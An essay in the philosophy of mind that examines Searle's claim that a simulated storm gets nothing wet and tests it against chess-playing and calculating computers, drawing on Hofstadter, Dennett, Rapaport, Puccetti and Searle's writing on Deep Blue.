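# The chess-playing computer as a reply to Searle's simulated storm

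## Searle's simulated storm and the chess computer

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against the idea that a computer could have a mind by running a program. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he argued that a simulation of understanding likewise understands nothing. A common reply is that simulating some activities seems to involve actually doing them. A program that simulates a chess player sends moves to a real opponent and sometimes wins, so it seems to play chess. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, so it seems to calculate. If the reply is right, calling something a simulation does not settle whether the real thing is also present, and one has to ask that separately for each activity.

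### Strong AI, weak AI and the Chinese room

Searle's paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with comments from 27 researchers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In it he attacks what he named strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that its program thereby explains how people think. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind because a program lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more exactly. In the encyclopedia's chess example, strong AI implies that computers really do play chess intelligently and make clever moves. Weak AI is only the view that simulating mental abilities is useful to psychologists and others, and it doesn't imply that the machine is intelligent.

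Searle's test case was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned, and storms out without paying or tipping. People say no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story never states this. Schank's program could answer such questions in the same way because it held general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand such stories.

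Searle argues against this by imagining himself locked in a room. He reads no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him, by the shapes of the symbols alone, which ones to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the sheets he returns answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either, and that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding.

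In Searle's terms, the man has syntax but lacks semantics. He has the shapes of the symbols and the rules for handling them, but he can't learn from these what the symbols mean. Searle also makes the point in terms of intentionality, the feature of a mental state by which it is about something, as a belief about a hamburger is about a hamburger. He holds that a program has no intentionality, whatever its users read into the output. He applies this to arithmetic too. A computer asked what 2 plus 2 equals will type "4", but on his account the "4" means nothing to the computer.

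### Simulation and duplication

Searle introduces the storm late in the paper, after answering six replies to the Chinese room, when he asks why so many people have believed that programs could make up a mind. He says he does not really know, but that the idea should have looked suspicious because computers simulate many things besides thought. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or supposes that "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched". Searle applies this to pain, love and understanding too. A computer simulates all of these the same way, with the right input and output and a program that turns the input into the output. Anyone who takes the simulation for the thing itself has, in Searle's phrase, confused simulation with duplication.

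A little later, Searle adds two examples from biology, saying that nobody would try to get milk by simulating lactation or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. These examples help his argument more than the fire and the storm do, because he pairs them with a positive claim about the mind. He holds that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation to depend on the particular chemistry that produces it.

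Searle doesn't formally define duplication, but he consistently uses it to mean reproducing a thing's causal powers, so that the same effects follow, whereas simulation reproduces the formal pattern of its steps. A program that tracks every reaction in a mammary gland simulates lactation, while a tank of cultured cells that produced milk would duplicate it. A duplicate can be artificial. Searle allows that a man-made nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that one with a different chemistry might too. He considers it an empirical question whether Martians with brains made of different stuff could have minds, just as it is an empirical question whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll.

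Searle argues that a program cannot duplicate a mind, however good the computer, because the program is separate from the hardware that runs it. The same program can run on an electronic computer, water pipes, wind machines, or the computer Joseph Weizenbaum described, made of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle thinks it is obvious that none of these comes to understand Chinese by running the program. One machine may have other causal powers that another running the same program lacks, but the program's only power is to produce the next stage of the formal process while the machine runs. Searle applies this argument even to a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could reproduce that pattern with pipes and valves and get correct answers, but neither he nor the pipes would understand them.

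That single power is not enough to make milk. It might be enough to play chess, since the next stage of a formal process can be a legal move. The chess reply relies on this possibility, which the examples of fire, rain and milk do not rule out.

On its own, the simulated storm proves less than Searle's tone suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's point that if X simulates Y, and Y has some property, it does not follow that X has the property. Searle is right about that, and strong AI cannot assume that a program understands because the person it simulates does. But it does not follow that X lacks the property either, so Searle still needs the Chinese room to show that understanding is absent. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who share Searle's hostility to strong AI, give the storm more weight in *From Maps to Metabolism* and see in it a principled asymmetry between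 formal description and physical fact. Their reading works if a running program is no more than a description. Several of Searle's critics, including Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, deny this. They hold that a program causes nothing while it sits on a shelf but becomes a physical process with effects of its own when a machine runs it.

Searle anticipated part of the chess reply. He expects someone to object that brains and computers both process information, whereas fires and rainstorms do not. He answers that this depends on what "information" means. If processing information requires intentionality, as it does when a person thinks about a sum, then the computer only handles shapes and does not process information. If it does not require intentionality, then the computer does process information, but so do typewriters, stomachs and rainstorms, because an observer can describe any of them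 as taking something in, transforming it and giving something out. Either way, the computer is no closer to the brain than the rainstorm is. A defender of the chess reply therefore has to find a sense of "playing chess" that requires less than understanding but still excludes what a stomach does.

Searle's simulated storm still appears in the literature on machine minds. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that people may rightly unplug an AI that begs for its continued existence. One of their reasons, for which they cite Searle's 1980 paper, is that a perfect simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated kidney does not filter blood and a simulated storm does not get the computer wet. Their case does not depend on this comparison alone, since they also hold that only a living thing, which continually produces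 its own parts and its own boundary, can be a subject of experience. The comparison gives little support to their conclusion for a reader who rejects that premise.

### How a chess program picks a move

Much of the argument about chess depends on what the machine does. A classical chess program uses game-tree search. It generates its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to some depth. It scores each position where the search stops, then works back from those scores to choose its move.

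Suppose the program plays White, has only two moves to consider, A and B, and looks ahead as far as Black's reply. Positive scores favor White and negative scores favor Black.

| White's move | Scores after Black's two replies | Score Black will choose | Worth of the move to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-scoring position in the tree, at +3, follows move A, but White reaches it only if Black blunders, and the program assumes that Black will not. Black chooses the lowest score available, so A leads to −2 and B leads to 0. White then takes the larger of the two. The value of the position is therefore max(min(+3, −2), min(+1, 0)) = max(−2, 0) = 0, and the program plays B.

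Programs that play serious chess do the same thing on a far larger tree. With some thirty legal moves in each position, two moves by each side give about 810,000 lines of play. Programmers save work by having the search skip branches that cannot change the outcome. If the program has found that B is worth 0, and then finds one reply to A that leads to −2, it need not examine the other reply, because A can no longer be the better move.

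None of these steps requires understanding what a bishop is or why anyone would want to win. A person could do them with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, wrote in 1948 of a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions in ordinary English that a human operator carries out one by one. The operator need not know the game, or even that he is playing it, and a string such as "N-KB3" may mean nothing to him. If he sat in a closed room and passed his strings under the door, the people outside might well think a strong player was inside.

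This is a chess version of the Chinese room, devised more than thirty years earlier. Searle himself later wrote a chess version to use against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Turing's version raises the same puzzle about who, if anyone, is playing chess or understanding Chinese. The operator may be playing chess without knowing it, or the player may be the whole system of operator, instructions and paper. Many of Searle's critics similarly say that the whole system in the Chinese room understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". This reply seems weaker for chess. If a man memorised Turing's instructions and answered every move with a good one, many people would think he was playing chess, though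 in a very odd way.

The chess program also differs from the simulated storm because it produces a move that the opponent has to answer, whereas a weather program produces numbers that somebody has to read as being about rain. The chess program can win without modeling how any human player thinks. The small tree above doesn't reproduce a grandmaster's train of thought, and it simulates a chess player only in the loose sense Searle allows, in which the right moves go in and come out. A faithful simulation would also have to reproduce, at some stated level of detail, how a human player arrives at a move.

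### Three answers about the chess machine

Some writers hold that a computer simulating chess really plays it, because chess consists of making moves under rules and the computer makes them. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) similarly say that a simulated calculator is a real calculator, since it performs addition and does not just describe it. They leave open whether simulated consciousness would likewise be real.

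Others hold that the machine only turns some shapes into others, and that only the people who read those shapes are playing chess or doing sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI this way, as the view that even a computer's seeming calculation is "only as-if calculation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske agreed in 1985 that adding machines do not literally add, and that people use them to add.

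On the remaining view, the machine plays chess but has no mind, because playing requires good moves produced in a suitable way, not understanding. One sentence in Searle's 1980 paper leans toward this view. He says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its calculation is only as-if. People who deny that the machine plays and people who say it plays mindlessly may agree about everything that goes on inside it and disagree only about what counts as playing. Showing that the machine plays would fall far short of establishing strong AI, which claims that the computer plays intelligently and understands what it is doing.

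## The view that a simulated calculation or chess game is a real one

People who hold that a chess computer really plays chess often argue from the simpler case of a sum. They accept that a simulated storm gets no one wet, but they deny that the storm is a good guide to everything else a computer can simulate.

1. The storm shows that simulated understanding isn't understanding only if a general principle holds: no simulation of a thing is itself a thing of that kind.
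2. A simulated calculation is a calculation.
3. So the general principle is false.
4. So the storm alone cannot show that simulated understanding isn't understanding, and one has to judge each kind of thing separately.

Searle needs something like the general principle to get from weather to minds. Without it, the storm is only one example of a simulation that lacks what the original has, and one example is weak evidence about other simulations. He doesn't state the principle outright in 1980, but he comes close to it later. Reichert's blog post *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* (June 2026) quotes a passage from *Consciousness and Language* in which Searle writes that a computational model of consciousness stands to consciousness as "the computational model of anything stands to the domain being modelled". Since "anything" includes arithmetic, a model of a calculation should,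 on that view, be as far from calculating as a model of London's weather is from wetting Londoners.

### Adding 27 and 15

Suppose a laptop runs a program that models the circuits of a pocket calculator. The user clicks on pictures of the keys to enter 27 + 15. The modeled circuits add 7 and 5 to get 12, keep the 2 and carry the 1. They then add 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, and the picture of the display shows 42.

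When a computer emulates a pocket calculator adding 27 and 15, the 42 it displays is the sum of those numbers. It is also a correct prediction of what the pocket calculator would have shown, but a user who wants the sum doesn't need the pocket calculator. A simulated storm doesn't help a gardener who wants rain, because the beds stay dry even if the weather program reports 30 millimeters. The emulated sum lacks nothing comparable to the water missing from the simulated storm.

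An emulated calculator has no plastic case, and if the program models a battery going flat, no real battery goes flat. In these respects it is like the simulated storm. Reichert uses the same example, which he credits to Shamil Chandaria, to ask whether consciousness is more like the calculation or more like the plastic and wires. The emulation's lack of plastic and wires does not settle that question.

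When a laptop emulates a calculator, the laptop does arithmetic of its own, and by means of it the emulation does different arithmetic, which is the arithmetic the user sees. One might object that the laptop was already a calculator, so it does the adding and the emulated calculator is only a picture of one. But suppose the original calculator has a fault and always loses the carried 1. Given 27 + 15, it keeps the 2 from the units, adds 2 and 1 in the tens, and shows 32. A faithful simulation also shows 32, although the laptop's circuits work perfectly and perform many correct additions to produce the wrong answer. The 32 comes from the design of the modeled circuit.

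Searle later raised a more radical objection, that even an ordinary calculator adds only relative to the people who use it. This objection applies equally to a pocket calculator and to an emulation of one, so it gives no reason to think that the original calculates and the simulation doesn't. The storm example was supposed to illustrate a difference of that kind.

### A program that plays like one particular person

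For the chess version, suppose programmers model a club player called Anna. She opens with the same few moves, trades queens whenever she can, and rarely looks more than two moves ahead. Their program reproduces these habits, sends its moves over the internet to a human opponent, Ben, and checkmates him on move 31.

Ben seems to have lost a game of chess to a computer. The computer's moves were all legal replies to his, and he is in checkmate. If he and his club had agreed beforehand to count the result, he could hardly dispute the loss by saying that his opponent was a simulation.

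The program still has no nerves and no wish to win, and Anna herself may be asleep, so it matters what the simulation is supposed to be a real instance of. The program is not Anna, and here Searle's principle seems right, because a model of a person is no more that person than a model of a storm is a storm. But the chess reply only needs to claim that the program's activity is chess. The checkmate doesn't support the further claim that there is a real player with a mind behind the game.

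Chess suits this argument because people already play it without any particular material. Two strong players can play blindfold, calling out their moves without a board, and others have played by postcard. A game held in a computer's memory is no further removed from a game with wooden pieces than these are.

The sum is a safer counterexample than the chess game. Few people think that adding requires wanting anything, but many would say that playing a game includes trying to win it. A critic might therefore insist that the program only produces moves in a game that Ben alone is playing. Even if the critic is right about chess, the reply survives, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle and the calculator provides it.

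### Hofstadter's cash register

Hofstadter (1981) gives the calculation reply in nearly this form in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue among three students, none of whom mentions Searle. They are discussing Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine thinks by seeing whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's. Chris and Pat suspect that a machine could pass by merely simulating thought, and Chris points out that a simulated hurricane doesn't flood the machine room. Sandy, who defends machine intelligence, then asks whether Pat would also call a computer's calculations fake.

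Pat concedes that the calculations are "not exactly fake", since the answers are right, but still sees only patterns in them and no understanding, as in the meshing gears of a cash register. Sandy agrees that a cash register doesn't feel what a schoolchild feels when doing sums, but asks whether that feeling is part of what "calculation" means. If it is, Sandy says, a program that really calculates will have to be very complicated, and will sometimes get careless, scrawl its answers illegibly and doodle on its paper.

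This is the most useful passage in the dialogue for the chess reply because it gives a reason to think the sum is complete. The cash register lacks a clerk's psychology, which a program would need in order to show how clerks think but not to get the total.

Sandy adds a second argument, adapted from Dennett. If a cash register can't calculate because it only spins its gears, then it can't spin its gears either, because it only follows the laws of physics. The same reasoning would show that people don't calculate, because they only manipulate mental symbols, which is only neurons firing, which is only physics. There would be no calculations or hurricanes, just particles. Sandy is right that describing the gears doesn't rule out describing a calculation. But the argument doesn't show which higher-level descriptions are true, since the fact that a stomach obeys physics is no reason to think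 it adds numbers.

Sandy also argues, less successfully, that a simulated hurricane is a real one. Sandy claims that anyone who looked at the computer's memory through the right "computational glasses" would see the devastation there as broken links and drastically altered values, and that simulated people inside a detailed enough program would feel the wind and the rain. Chris objects that with a free choice of glasses one could call anything a hurricane. Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but returns to the idea when imagining a simulation of every atom.

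The chess reply is better off without the claim that simulated hurricanes are real hurricanes, because the reply depends on a difference between hurricanes and sums that this claim removes. In *Rain and the brain*, a short popular essay, Morris maintains that things do get wet inside the simulation. His second argument, which doesn't need the first, is that thought and weather belong to different categories, so denying simulated consciousness is like denying that a computation in a simulation is a computation.

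Hofstadter is enthusiastic about thinking machines but guarded about chess. In his dialogue, Sandy grants that a machine can play a good game, and that this involves a lot of decision making, but flatly denies that it is conscious. Sandy says the program has turned playing into repeatedly comparing numbers and choosing the biggest, that it does "just enough to play a game of chess and nothing more", and that it has no idea what winning and losing are. The dialogue therefore supports the claim that the machine plays chess, but not the inference that it has a mind.

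Sandy uses a separate argument to extend the claim from sums to thought. Billions of physically different brains all think, Sandy reasons, so thought must depend on the abstract pattern of activity and not the medium it occurs in. Pat immediately points out that one would still have to find out whether the same pattern occurs inside the computer. Sandy relies on the Turing test for that, and Chris answers that the test examines the machine only from the outside.

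### Dennett on hurricanes, milk and control

Dennett used a simulated hurricane as an example before Searle used the storm. In an article on whether anyone could build a machine that feels pain, Dennett (1978) complains that philosophers have often misunderstood why researchers simulate things. A model doesn't have to be indistinguishable from what it models. Meteorologists can learn from a good simulation of a hurricane even though nobody standing next to it gets wet or windblown.

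Dennett, one of Searle's best-known opponents, had thus accepted two years earlier that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, but he meant this as a remark about method, specifically what a model is for. It leaves open whether some models also have the property they model, and it does not concern sums or games. Chris, in the coffeehouse dialogue, draws a stronger conclusion from the hurricane than Dennett did.

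In *The milk of human intentionality*, a commentary on Searle's paper, Dennett (1980) discusses the other comparison, with lactation. He says that Searle can't really view intentionality as a marvelous mental fluid, and wonders what else Searle could mean. He thinks Searle's concern with the internal properties of control systems is a misconceived attempt to capture the point of view of a conscious agent from the inside. Searle replied that he did not think of intentionality as a fluid.

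If the brain's product isn't like milk, it might be like control. Dennett later distinguished Searle's claim that no program by itself could produce mental states with content, as a brain does, from the claim that no programmed computer could control swift behavior as a brain does. He finds the claim about control much easier to defend, and he suspects that many people accept Searle's claim because they mistake it for that one.

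Simulated control can be real control, which matters to the chess reply. If an elevator's controller breaks down and an engineer connects the motor to a laptop running a simulation of the controller, the elevator will stop at the right floors again. The simulation even meets Searle's own standard for duplication, because it has the same effects as the original controller. By contrast, no simulation of a mammary gland, however good, produces milk.

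Control is a slightly weaker example than addition. The simulated controller moves only a simulated elevator until the engineer connects the laptop to the motor, whereas the 42 is already complete on the screen. The program that plays like Anna is between the two, because it needs a connection to Ben, but the connection only has to carry the names of moves.

Searle can accept all of this. His Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding, so he has no reason to deny that a machine could control an elevator or a chess game. The disagreement is about whether understanding is anything more than such control. Calling the brain's product "control" favors the view that it isn't, while calling it something like milk favors the view that it is.

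### Rapaport's simulated understanding

The computer scientist Rapaport (1985) gives the boldest version of the reply in *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room*, where he holds that simulated understanding is understanding. He bases this on the distinction programmers routinely draw between an abstract data type and its various implementations.

His main example is a stack, a collection in which new items go on top and only the top item can come off, like trays in a cafeteria. The programming language Pascal has no built-in stacks, but it has arrays, which are rows of cells that a program can read or change in any order. A programmer who always takes items out of an array in last-in, first-out order has, for all practical purposes, a stack. Another programmer could build an equally real stack from a linked list, which is a quite different structure.

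Rapaport proposes that understanding is an abstraction that a brain implements in one way and a computer in another. The two implementations needn't be alike in every respect. Searle imagined a simulated brain made of beer cans and windmills and programmed to simulate thirst. Rapaport allows that its thirst might not feel the way human thirst does, but he would still call it thirst.

His examples are stacks, recorded music, the natural numbers and liquids, not calculators or chess. He points out that a recording of music is music, and that any sequence that satisfies Peano's axioms, the standard rules for the counting numbers, is a sequence of natural numbers. The number example is the closest to the emulated calculator and supports that case well.

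The example of liquids supports Rapaport's argument less well. Water and alcohol are both liquids although their molecules differ, so liquids also have several implementations. But a program that simulates water can't be poured into a glass, so a kind of thing can have many implementations without any computer program being one of them. Rapaport's argument therefore supports machine understanding only if understanding is more like a stack than a liquid. He mostly assumes this when he says there can be a computational notion of understanding. Searle could agree that such a notion exists but deny that it captures what people have when they understand a story.

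Rapaport fairly objects in return that Searle's account of causal powers is circular. Searle says that a machine would need the causal powers of the brain, but he identifies these as the powers that produce perception, understanding and other intentional phenomena. This gives nobody a way to check whether a given computer has them.

### How far one counterexample goes

Searle's storm example rests on the general principle that a simulation of something is never a real instance of it. An emulated calculator is a counterexample, because it really calculates. Some simulations are therefore instances of what they simulate, but this doesn't show whether simulated understanding is real understanding.

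Morris tries to extend the argument from computation to consciousness by claiming that we know of both only from their output. This is plausible for a sum, where the user wants the output and can check it. A machine's answers may be evidence of consciousness, but anyone who treats the two cases alike has assumed that the Chinese room argument fails.

Searle can also fall back on a weaker principle, similar to Copeland's point, that a simulation of a thing is not necessarily a thing of that kind. The calculator is no counterexample, because a program could simulate a pocket calculator by modeling how its case cools, without ever adding the user's numbers. The emulation adds because of what it does with the digits. On the weaker principle, the storm example only shifts the burden of proof to those who say that a program understands. Reichert accepts the principle and reads the neuroscientist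 Anil Seth's recent use of the storm as a reminder of it.

Falling back on the weaker principle does little damage to Searle's case, because that case rests on the Chinese room. The abstract of his 1980 paper doesn't mention storms. But if the Chinese room argument fails, the weaker principle isn't enough to establish his conclusion.

It is hard to say how heavy the burden of proof is. Simulated fires don't burn and simulated galaxies exert no gravitational pull, and a long list of such cases might create a presumption that a simulated mind is not a real one. But a list of sums, chess games and recorded music could create the opposite presumption. The number of examples matters less than which of them understanding resembles.

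### The choice of rain

This is also the basis of the charge that the storm example begs the question. The charge appeared in 2009 on Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, in a post on a paper by John Mark Bishop, who had cited the storm against computational theories of the mind. According to the post, rain has to be made of water, so comparing consciousness to rain assumes that consciousness also depends on its material, which the computational theory denies. The blogger gave letters as a contrary example. He had written some on his PC and sent them as email attachments, so they never existed on paper, but he did not regard them as simulated letters.

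A reader named John Davey objected in the comments that this misses the point. He argued that consciousness is a physical phenomenon, as rain is, and that logical processes can't generate physical phenomena, so defenders of AI have the burden of showing otherwise. The blogger replied, rightly, it seems, that the storm is then a persuasive way of asserting Searle's view and not an argument for it. Davey's case also assumes that a running computer is only a logical process, which Dennett and Chalmers deny.

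Reichert finds two arguments in Searle's storm example. The first is that a simulation of consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake, but nobody in the debate holds that fake consciousness is real. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how a system's states affect one another and its behavior, claim that a computer might really be conscious. The second argument is that a simulated brain isn't a brain and therefore isn't conscious. The simulated brain has no proteins, and modeling the mass of molecules doesn't give it mass, but the dispute is over whether it needs these things to be conscious.

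Reichert argues that people who simply assume a simulated brain would be conscious are also begging the question. Anyone who offers the calculator as proof that understanding can be copied has picked a comparison that suits their view, just as Searle did with rain.

He also suspects that the word "simulation" causes much of the trouble. The same equations describe a weight on a spring and a swinging pendulum, so a computer solving them could be simulating either, and nothing in the machine determines which. A functionalist doesn't need to know which, only whether two systems carry out the same computation. The emulated calculator supports this view. If the programmer had invented the circuit, and no pocket calculator like it had ever existed, the program would not simulate any real device, but it would still add 27 and 15 and show 42.

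## Searle's answer that the chess machine only manipulates symbols

Searle answers that the emulated calculator does not deal with numbers, and that the program that plays like Anna does not deal with chess. Each machine turns some shapes into other shapes, and its builders and users read those shapes as sums or moves. He gave this answer in 1980, defended it against Dennett in 1982, and applied it to Deep Blue in 1999.

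If the chess machine only manipulates symbols, it might follow that the machine doesn't understand chess or, more boldly, that it doesn't play chess at all. Many people who think the machine plays chess would accept the first conclusion. Only the second contradicts the chess reply, and Searle argues for it much less fully.

### Information processing and the stomach

People who think a simulated mind differs from a simulated storm often argue that minds process information and storms don't. Searle lists this first among the reasons people came to believe that programs could think, and he tries to rebut it with a dilemma about the word "information". If processing information requires meaning, then computers don't do it, and if it doesn't require meaning, then stomachs do it too.

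Suppose the information is that Black's queen is under attack. A human player who notices this is thinking about the queen. According to Searle, the computer only holds symbols that its programmers chose to stand for the queen and the squares. He adds that giving the machine a note explaining what the symbols stand for wouldn't help, because the note would consist of more symbols, which would also mean nothing to the machine.

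Someone who drops the demand for meaning may naturally object that a stomach takes in food, whereas the computer takes in facts about a game. Searle considers this objection when he discusses the Chinese room. He replies that the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man inside. The programmers and readers supply the information, and they could treat the contents of a stomach as information too.

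Searle cares about this because he thinks a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from other things by facts about the things themselves. If the difference depended on the observer, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that if this were literally true, it would ruin AI as a study of the mind, because its purpose was to learn what distinguishes minds from thermostats.

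The dilemma works well against someone who argues that a computer has a mind because it processes information. It works less well against someone who says only that the computer plays chess, because playing chess falls between the two options. Ben, the human opponent, needs a legal reply to whatever move he makes, and a stomach can't provide one. An observer could match the moves of a finished game to successive states of a stomach, but then the observer would have supplied the moves. Searle can still say that a reply is legal only to somebody who knows chess, and he later extended this thought into the claim that computation itself is relative to observers. But that is a different objection from saying that the computer is no more a chess player than the stomach is.

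### Puccetti's chess room

Roland Puccetti, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, brought chess into the debate in one of the commentaries published with Searle's 1980 paper. He thought Searle's argument about Chinese succeeded and wanted to use it against chess programs too.

Puccetti imagines an intelligent man in Chad, from a culture without chess. The man sits at a console that displays the numbers 1 to 8, the letters R, N, B, K, Q and P, and the words WHITE and BLACK. His instructors tell him that he is WHITE, that WHITE goes first, and that P-K4 is a good way to begin. He doesn't know that, in the chess notation of the time, P-K4 as a first move means moving the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. He presses the keys and waits, and the console shows three possible replies for BLACK and, for two of them, some continuations with scores.

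| Black's reply to P-K4 | White's next code | Scores after Black's answers | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-K4 | N-KB3 | +1, +1 | +1 |
| P-K4 | B-B4 | 0, +3 | 0 |
| P-QB4 | N-KB3 | +7, +4, +8 | +4 |

The man has orders to reject any code that leads to a score below +1. He therefore drops B-B4, which could lead to 0, and keeps N-KB3 unless he finds something better. Puccetti says the man does find something better, with scores of +7, +4 and +8. This looks like a slip, because Black decides between P-K4 and P-QB4, and if Black chooses P-K4, White can count on no more than +1. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because a man with correct instructions would know just as little about what he was doing.

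The operator of Turing's 1948 paper machine was in much the same position. Puccetti argues that the machine doesn't understand chess because its operator doesn't. The man performs the same operations as the program, though so slowly that he could only play by post, so those operations can't amount to understanding chess. Puccetti adds that this holds whether the program follows one line to its end before trying the next or examines all the moves at one level before going deeper.

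Puccetti concludes only that the program hasn't "duplicated" chess understanding, a word he borrows from Searle. He says outright that such programs play chess, and that one had done so with striking success in recent competition. He even allows that a machine might play the game intelligently without understanding it. Denying that the machine plays would require an argument that Puccetti doesn't provide.

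Puccetti's other argument concerns CHESS 4.5, the most successful chess program up to that time. Its programmers, Slate and Atkin, had written that the part that scores positions "understands" that leaving a piece undefended is bad and that attacking two enemy pieces at once is good. Puccetti answers with an endgame from their account. White has only a king, and Black has a king and one pawn advancing to become a queen. White's king can move next to the pawn and take it a move later, which leaves only the two kings, so the game is a draw.

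CHESS 4.5 starts by scoring White's six legal moves after looking one move ahead. It gives the right move −106 and the others between −114 and −129. The right move scores highest only because one of the program's rules rewards a king for standing near an enemy pawn. The program has to search two half-moves further to find that White wins the pawn against every defense. Slate and Atkin admit that in a tournament it would have searched perhaps twelve half-moves deep for the same result, because it can't recognize that the game is a draw when only the kings are left. Puccetti asks why anyone should say that a program understands double attacks if it doesn't understand even this.

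This argument is weaker than the one about the man at the console. A programmer could add a rule that two bare kings make a draw, and the example would no longer work. A human beginner may also understand double attacks but play endgames badly. Searle took a stronger position in his reply to the commentators, several of whom thought a better program would defeat his argument. He said his objection applies to any formal program, however good, because a man could follow it without understanding. If he is right, the mistakes of CHESS 4.5 are irrelevant, and a program that played endgames perfectly would understand no more than CHESS 4.5 does.

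In that reply, Searle thanked Puccetti for his support but didn't discuss chess. He told another commentator, Martin Ringle, that anything can be formally simulated, and that in each case it is an empirical question whether the simulation also duplicates the causal features of the original. The question wouldn't be empirical if he believed that no simulation is ever the real thing, so in 1980 he seems to have held only that a simulation need not be the real thing. The emulated calculator doesn't refute that.

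The psychologist William Smythe objected that the man in the room reads his rules in English and decides to follow them, whereas a computer can have its basic operations built into its hardware, so nobody has to read them. Searle replied that one could build the program into the man too, and that he would then produce Chinese answers automatically but still wouldn't understand them.

The chess version of this reply gives the bold conclusion some support. Puccetti's man at least presses the keys on purpose. If a man's hand jerked out N-KB3 whenever he saw certain marks, few people would say that he was playing chess, and a computer seems more like this man than like Puccetti's. A defender of the machine has to say that the player in such a case is the whole mechanism, including the man's hand, rather than the man.

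### "The Myth of the Computer" and the two locomotives

Searle's critics had already made a similar argument about the Chinese room. According to their systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, not the man in the room. Searle attacked this reply again in *The Myth of the Computer*, his April 1982 review of *The Mind's I*, a book edited by Hofstadter and Dennett that reprinted his paper with a critical response. In June, The New York Review of Books published a letter from Dennett responding to the review, with an answer from Searle.

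Searle and Dennett quarreled partly over a misquotation. Searle had written that a man and "bits of paper" together could not plausibly understand Chinese, but his critics quoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". Dennett apologized but said that even the correct phrase made the system sound too small. He suggested thinking of a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a system that might well have powers none of its parts has.

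Dennett said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a person digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that the comparison depends on the verb. A stomach digests pizza but doesn't eat it, and no part of a person enjoys it.

"Play" seems to be more like "eat", which we say of a whole person, than like "digest", which we can also say of a stomach. Kasparov plays chess, and it would be odd to say that some region of his brain does. If so, it is a mistake to look for the part of the chess room that plays. Even if neither the man, the book nor the paper is a chess player, it doesn't follow that there is no player.

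Searle accepted that a whole system can have properties that its parts lack, but argued that the whole system can no more attach meanings to the Chinese symbols than the man can. Making the system as large as the Library of Congress only adds symbols. This is a fair reply to Dennett on understanding, since Dennett's letter explains why the system might understand but not how it gets from shapes to meanings. But unless playing chess also requires those meanings, the reply doesn't show that the system can't play.

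Dennett also says in his letter that Searle admitted to him several times in conversation that a program running on a silicon chip, or even on a contraption of beer cans, could in principle duplicate all the "control powers" of a human brain. A computer's real control of an oil refinery is one such power. Searle's printed answer doesn't dispute Dennett's account of these conversations. Searle says that a robot run by beer cans could behave exactly like a person and still have no mental states.

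Searle compares a steam locomotive with an electric one to show that there is nothing absurd in this. They can pull the same train at the same speed although they work on quite different principles. This supports his point about minds, because producing the same results doesn't prove that two things work the same way inside. But both locomotives really pull the train. If Kasparov and Deep Blue are related in the same way, both really play chess and only their methods differ. Searle's example therefore fits the modest conclusion, that Deep Blue plays chess differently, much better than the bold one, that it doesn't play chess at all.

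In the same answer, Searle mocks strong AI for implying that beer cans running the right program would have to feel thirsty, worry about tax deductions and think Proust a better writer than Balzac. The mockery is effective because these claims are absurd. It is less effective for chess, because someone who lost to a heap of beer cans that returned a good move every few weeks might well say that it had beaten him.

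### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Searle wrote about a real chess machine, Deep Blue, in *I Married a Computer* (The New York Review of Books, April 1999), his review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts in the book that people will move their minds onto computers within a few decades. He had earlier predicted, to within a year, when a machine would beat the world chess champion. Searle therefore took care to explain why Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was no evidence for the prediction about minds.

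Searle suspected that the public imagined the same sort of thing going on inside Deep Blue as inside Kasparov, only better. Kasparov was studying the position on the board, trying to work out his next move and planning his overall strategy. He was probably thinking about earlier matches and what it would mean to lose. "Kasparov was, quite literally, playing chess," Searle writes, and he says that nothing remotely like this happened in the machine.

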